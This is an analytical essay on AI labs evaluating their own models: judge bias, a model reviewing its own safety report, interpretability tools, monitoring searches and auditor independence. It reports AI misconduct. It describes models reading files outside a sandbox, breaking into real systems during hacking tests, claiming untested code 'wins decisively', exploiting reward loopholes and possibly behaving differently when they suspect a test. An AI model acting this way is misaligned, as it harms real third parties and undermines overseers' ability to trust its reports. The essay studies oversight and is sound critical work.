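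A judge from another company would help only to the extent that it had different blind spots, and models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) cites research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. The best monitor for a model might therefore be one built from the same base model, but it might also share that model's values and blind spots. In Garg's own experiment, judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, yet they favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A judge's scores can therefore depend on its character even when it shows little favouritism.

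### Telling Claude that Claude wrote it

Anthropic tests for one kind of favouritism, which it calls self-recognition bias. It gives a model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user or acting without permission, and tells the model either that Claude produced the transcript or that another leading model did. As in Chae and colleagues' experiment, only the label changes.

Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points more lenient, on a ten-point scale, when told that the culprit was Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. *Section 4b*, a summary of an earlier card, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and more noticeable favouritism in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

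An average of 0.1 could mean a tenth of a point on every transcript, which would rarely change a decision, or a full point on one transcript in ten, which might change several. The bias didn't affect the audit of Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5 was the judge, but it would matter if Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 judge a later model.

This test can't detect a preference for Claude's style, because the style is the same under both labels. In the experiment with doctors' questions, models ranked their own answers too high even though nobody had told them who wrote what. Anthropic could look for that preference by having judges from several companies score the same unlabelled transcripts, some by Claude and some by other models, and comparing the scores with human experts' verdicts.

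### A review of the report on Claude

Before publishing the card, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the alignment section and decide whether the draft misrepresented what the staff believed or left out important concerns. The company gave Mythos 5 access to many internal message channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and let it send other AI agents to look into particular points. Anthropic asked it not to read earlier reviews of this kind, so that they wouldn't influence it.

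Mythos 5 called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" and reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. It also expressed reservations about what the company had left out.

- The draft described one incident in which the model had read files outside its *sandbox*, the closed environment for a test. Staff had grouped this with two other worrying observations, which the draft covered only in general terms.
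- It omitted a borderline audit result about sensitive content.
- Its list of blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

Anthropic published the review and replied to it. It said that it could not describe the two other observations without permission from third parties, and that it considered them less worrying than the one it had reported. It also said that the borderline result was within the margin of error and that no feasible number of tests could measure rare behaviours well.

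The reservations make the review more useful than simple approval, because they tell readers about two observations they would not have known to ask about. But Mythos 5 compared the draft with the staff's own discussions, so if all the staff had missed a fault in the model, the draft would still have matched. The review therefore checks whether the company reported its findings honestly, and only indirectly whether the model is safe.

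Anthropic fairly describes the review as an experimental source of additional assurance. An outside auditor could make the same comparison without sharing Claude's training, if Anthropic let the auditor read its internal messages.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model can also affect its own assessment by working on the tests. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had helped debug the tools used to evaluate it. This may have done no harm, but a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of error may also leave that error in the tools.

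The company also cannot learn what a model is like simply by asking it. According to its card, Mythos 5 asked Anthropic to check its reports about itself against evidence from its internal workings. The request is sensible, but a model whose reports were inaccurate could make it too. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the concern the model expressed most often was that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

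A *natural language autoencoder* can provide such evidence. It turns the pattern of activity inside a model at one point in a text into a description in words. In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions at that point in the text included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session", which we know is correct. The tool's errors also have partly different causes from errors in the model's own statements, so it can serve as an outside check on them.

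However, the anchor isn't fully independent. A Claude-based investigator used the tool to search for discrepancies, and Claude sorted the findings into groups, which people then reviewed. Other monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so this search was unlikely to find faults that the monitoring had missed.

Evidence from inside a model can also suggest that it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model linked awareness of being tested to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for offering hardly any estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

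This is a serious gap. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The audit could also make it look less safe than it is. As Mowshowitz points out, a model may break a rule because it has correctly worked out that the situation is fake and nobody will get hurt.

### Incidents that the internal tests missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set for Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the institute had also given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the September card, Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught such cases after its own evaluations failed to.

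Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the gap only while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, before METR had read the missing transcripts.

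The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. No group of people could have read that many in a reasonable time, which is a strong practical reason for using AI judges.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a small test of the search. A search that detects only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The search's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like, which may have made those incidents easier to find than others.

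Human reviewers caught a different problem during the training of Mythos 5.1. Some tasks in which the model operated a computer rewarded it for guessing passwords. Anthropic then examined all the tasks of this type and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The company had checked for such flaws beforehand with older, weaker models, which missed loopholes that the new model later found. Any chain of overseers runs this risk when a weaker system has to check a stronger one. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from future training, and reports that weaker models find more of the loopholes when it gives them more computing time and better instructions.

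### Who chooses and pays the outsiders

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants Claude to have and contains an argument against letting a model certify itself. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because a model may have flawed values or mistaken views. A model with flawed values would use them to judge its own conduct and so might see nothing wrong, much as Smith's Athenian could consult an imaginary spectator and still approve of abandoning newborns.

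Human overseers make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 endorsed the company's constitution slightly more than Mythos 5 had. This is weak evidence that the constitution is right, because Anthropic trained the model to hold the values in it.

The constitution's argument leaves open which humans should do the overseeing. Anthropic's staff run most of the tests, and the company decides whether the results cross the danger thresholds in its own policy. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) describes these decisions as largely a matter of overall impression. He agrees with most of them but objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has an interest in releasing its models, so it is to some extent judging its own case.

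METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research, and disclosed the terms of its work. Anthropic paid no fee but supplied most of the evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. These terms gave Anthropic a good deal of influence over what the evaluators saw, though they don't make the findings wrong.

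Outsiders without such access have to rely on what a developer publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It examined how transparent and verifiable the cards were and did not evaluate the models themselves.

A developer could give an outside auditor more access than that. But an auditor the developer chose and paid would have the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat had before the trial. The changes the trial tested, such as assigning auditors at random, might work for AI companies too.
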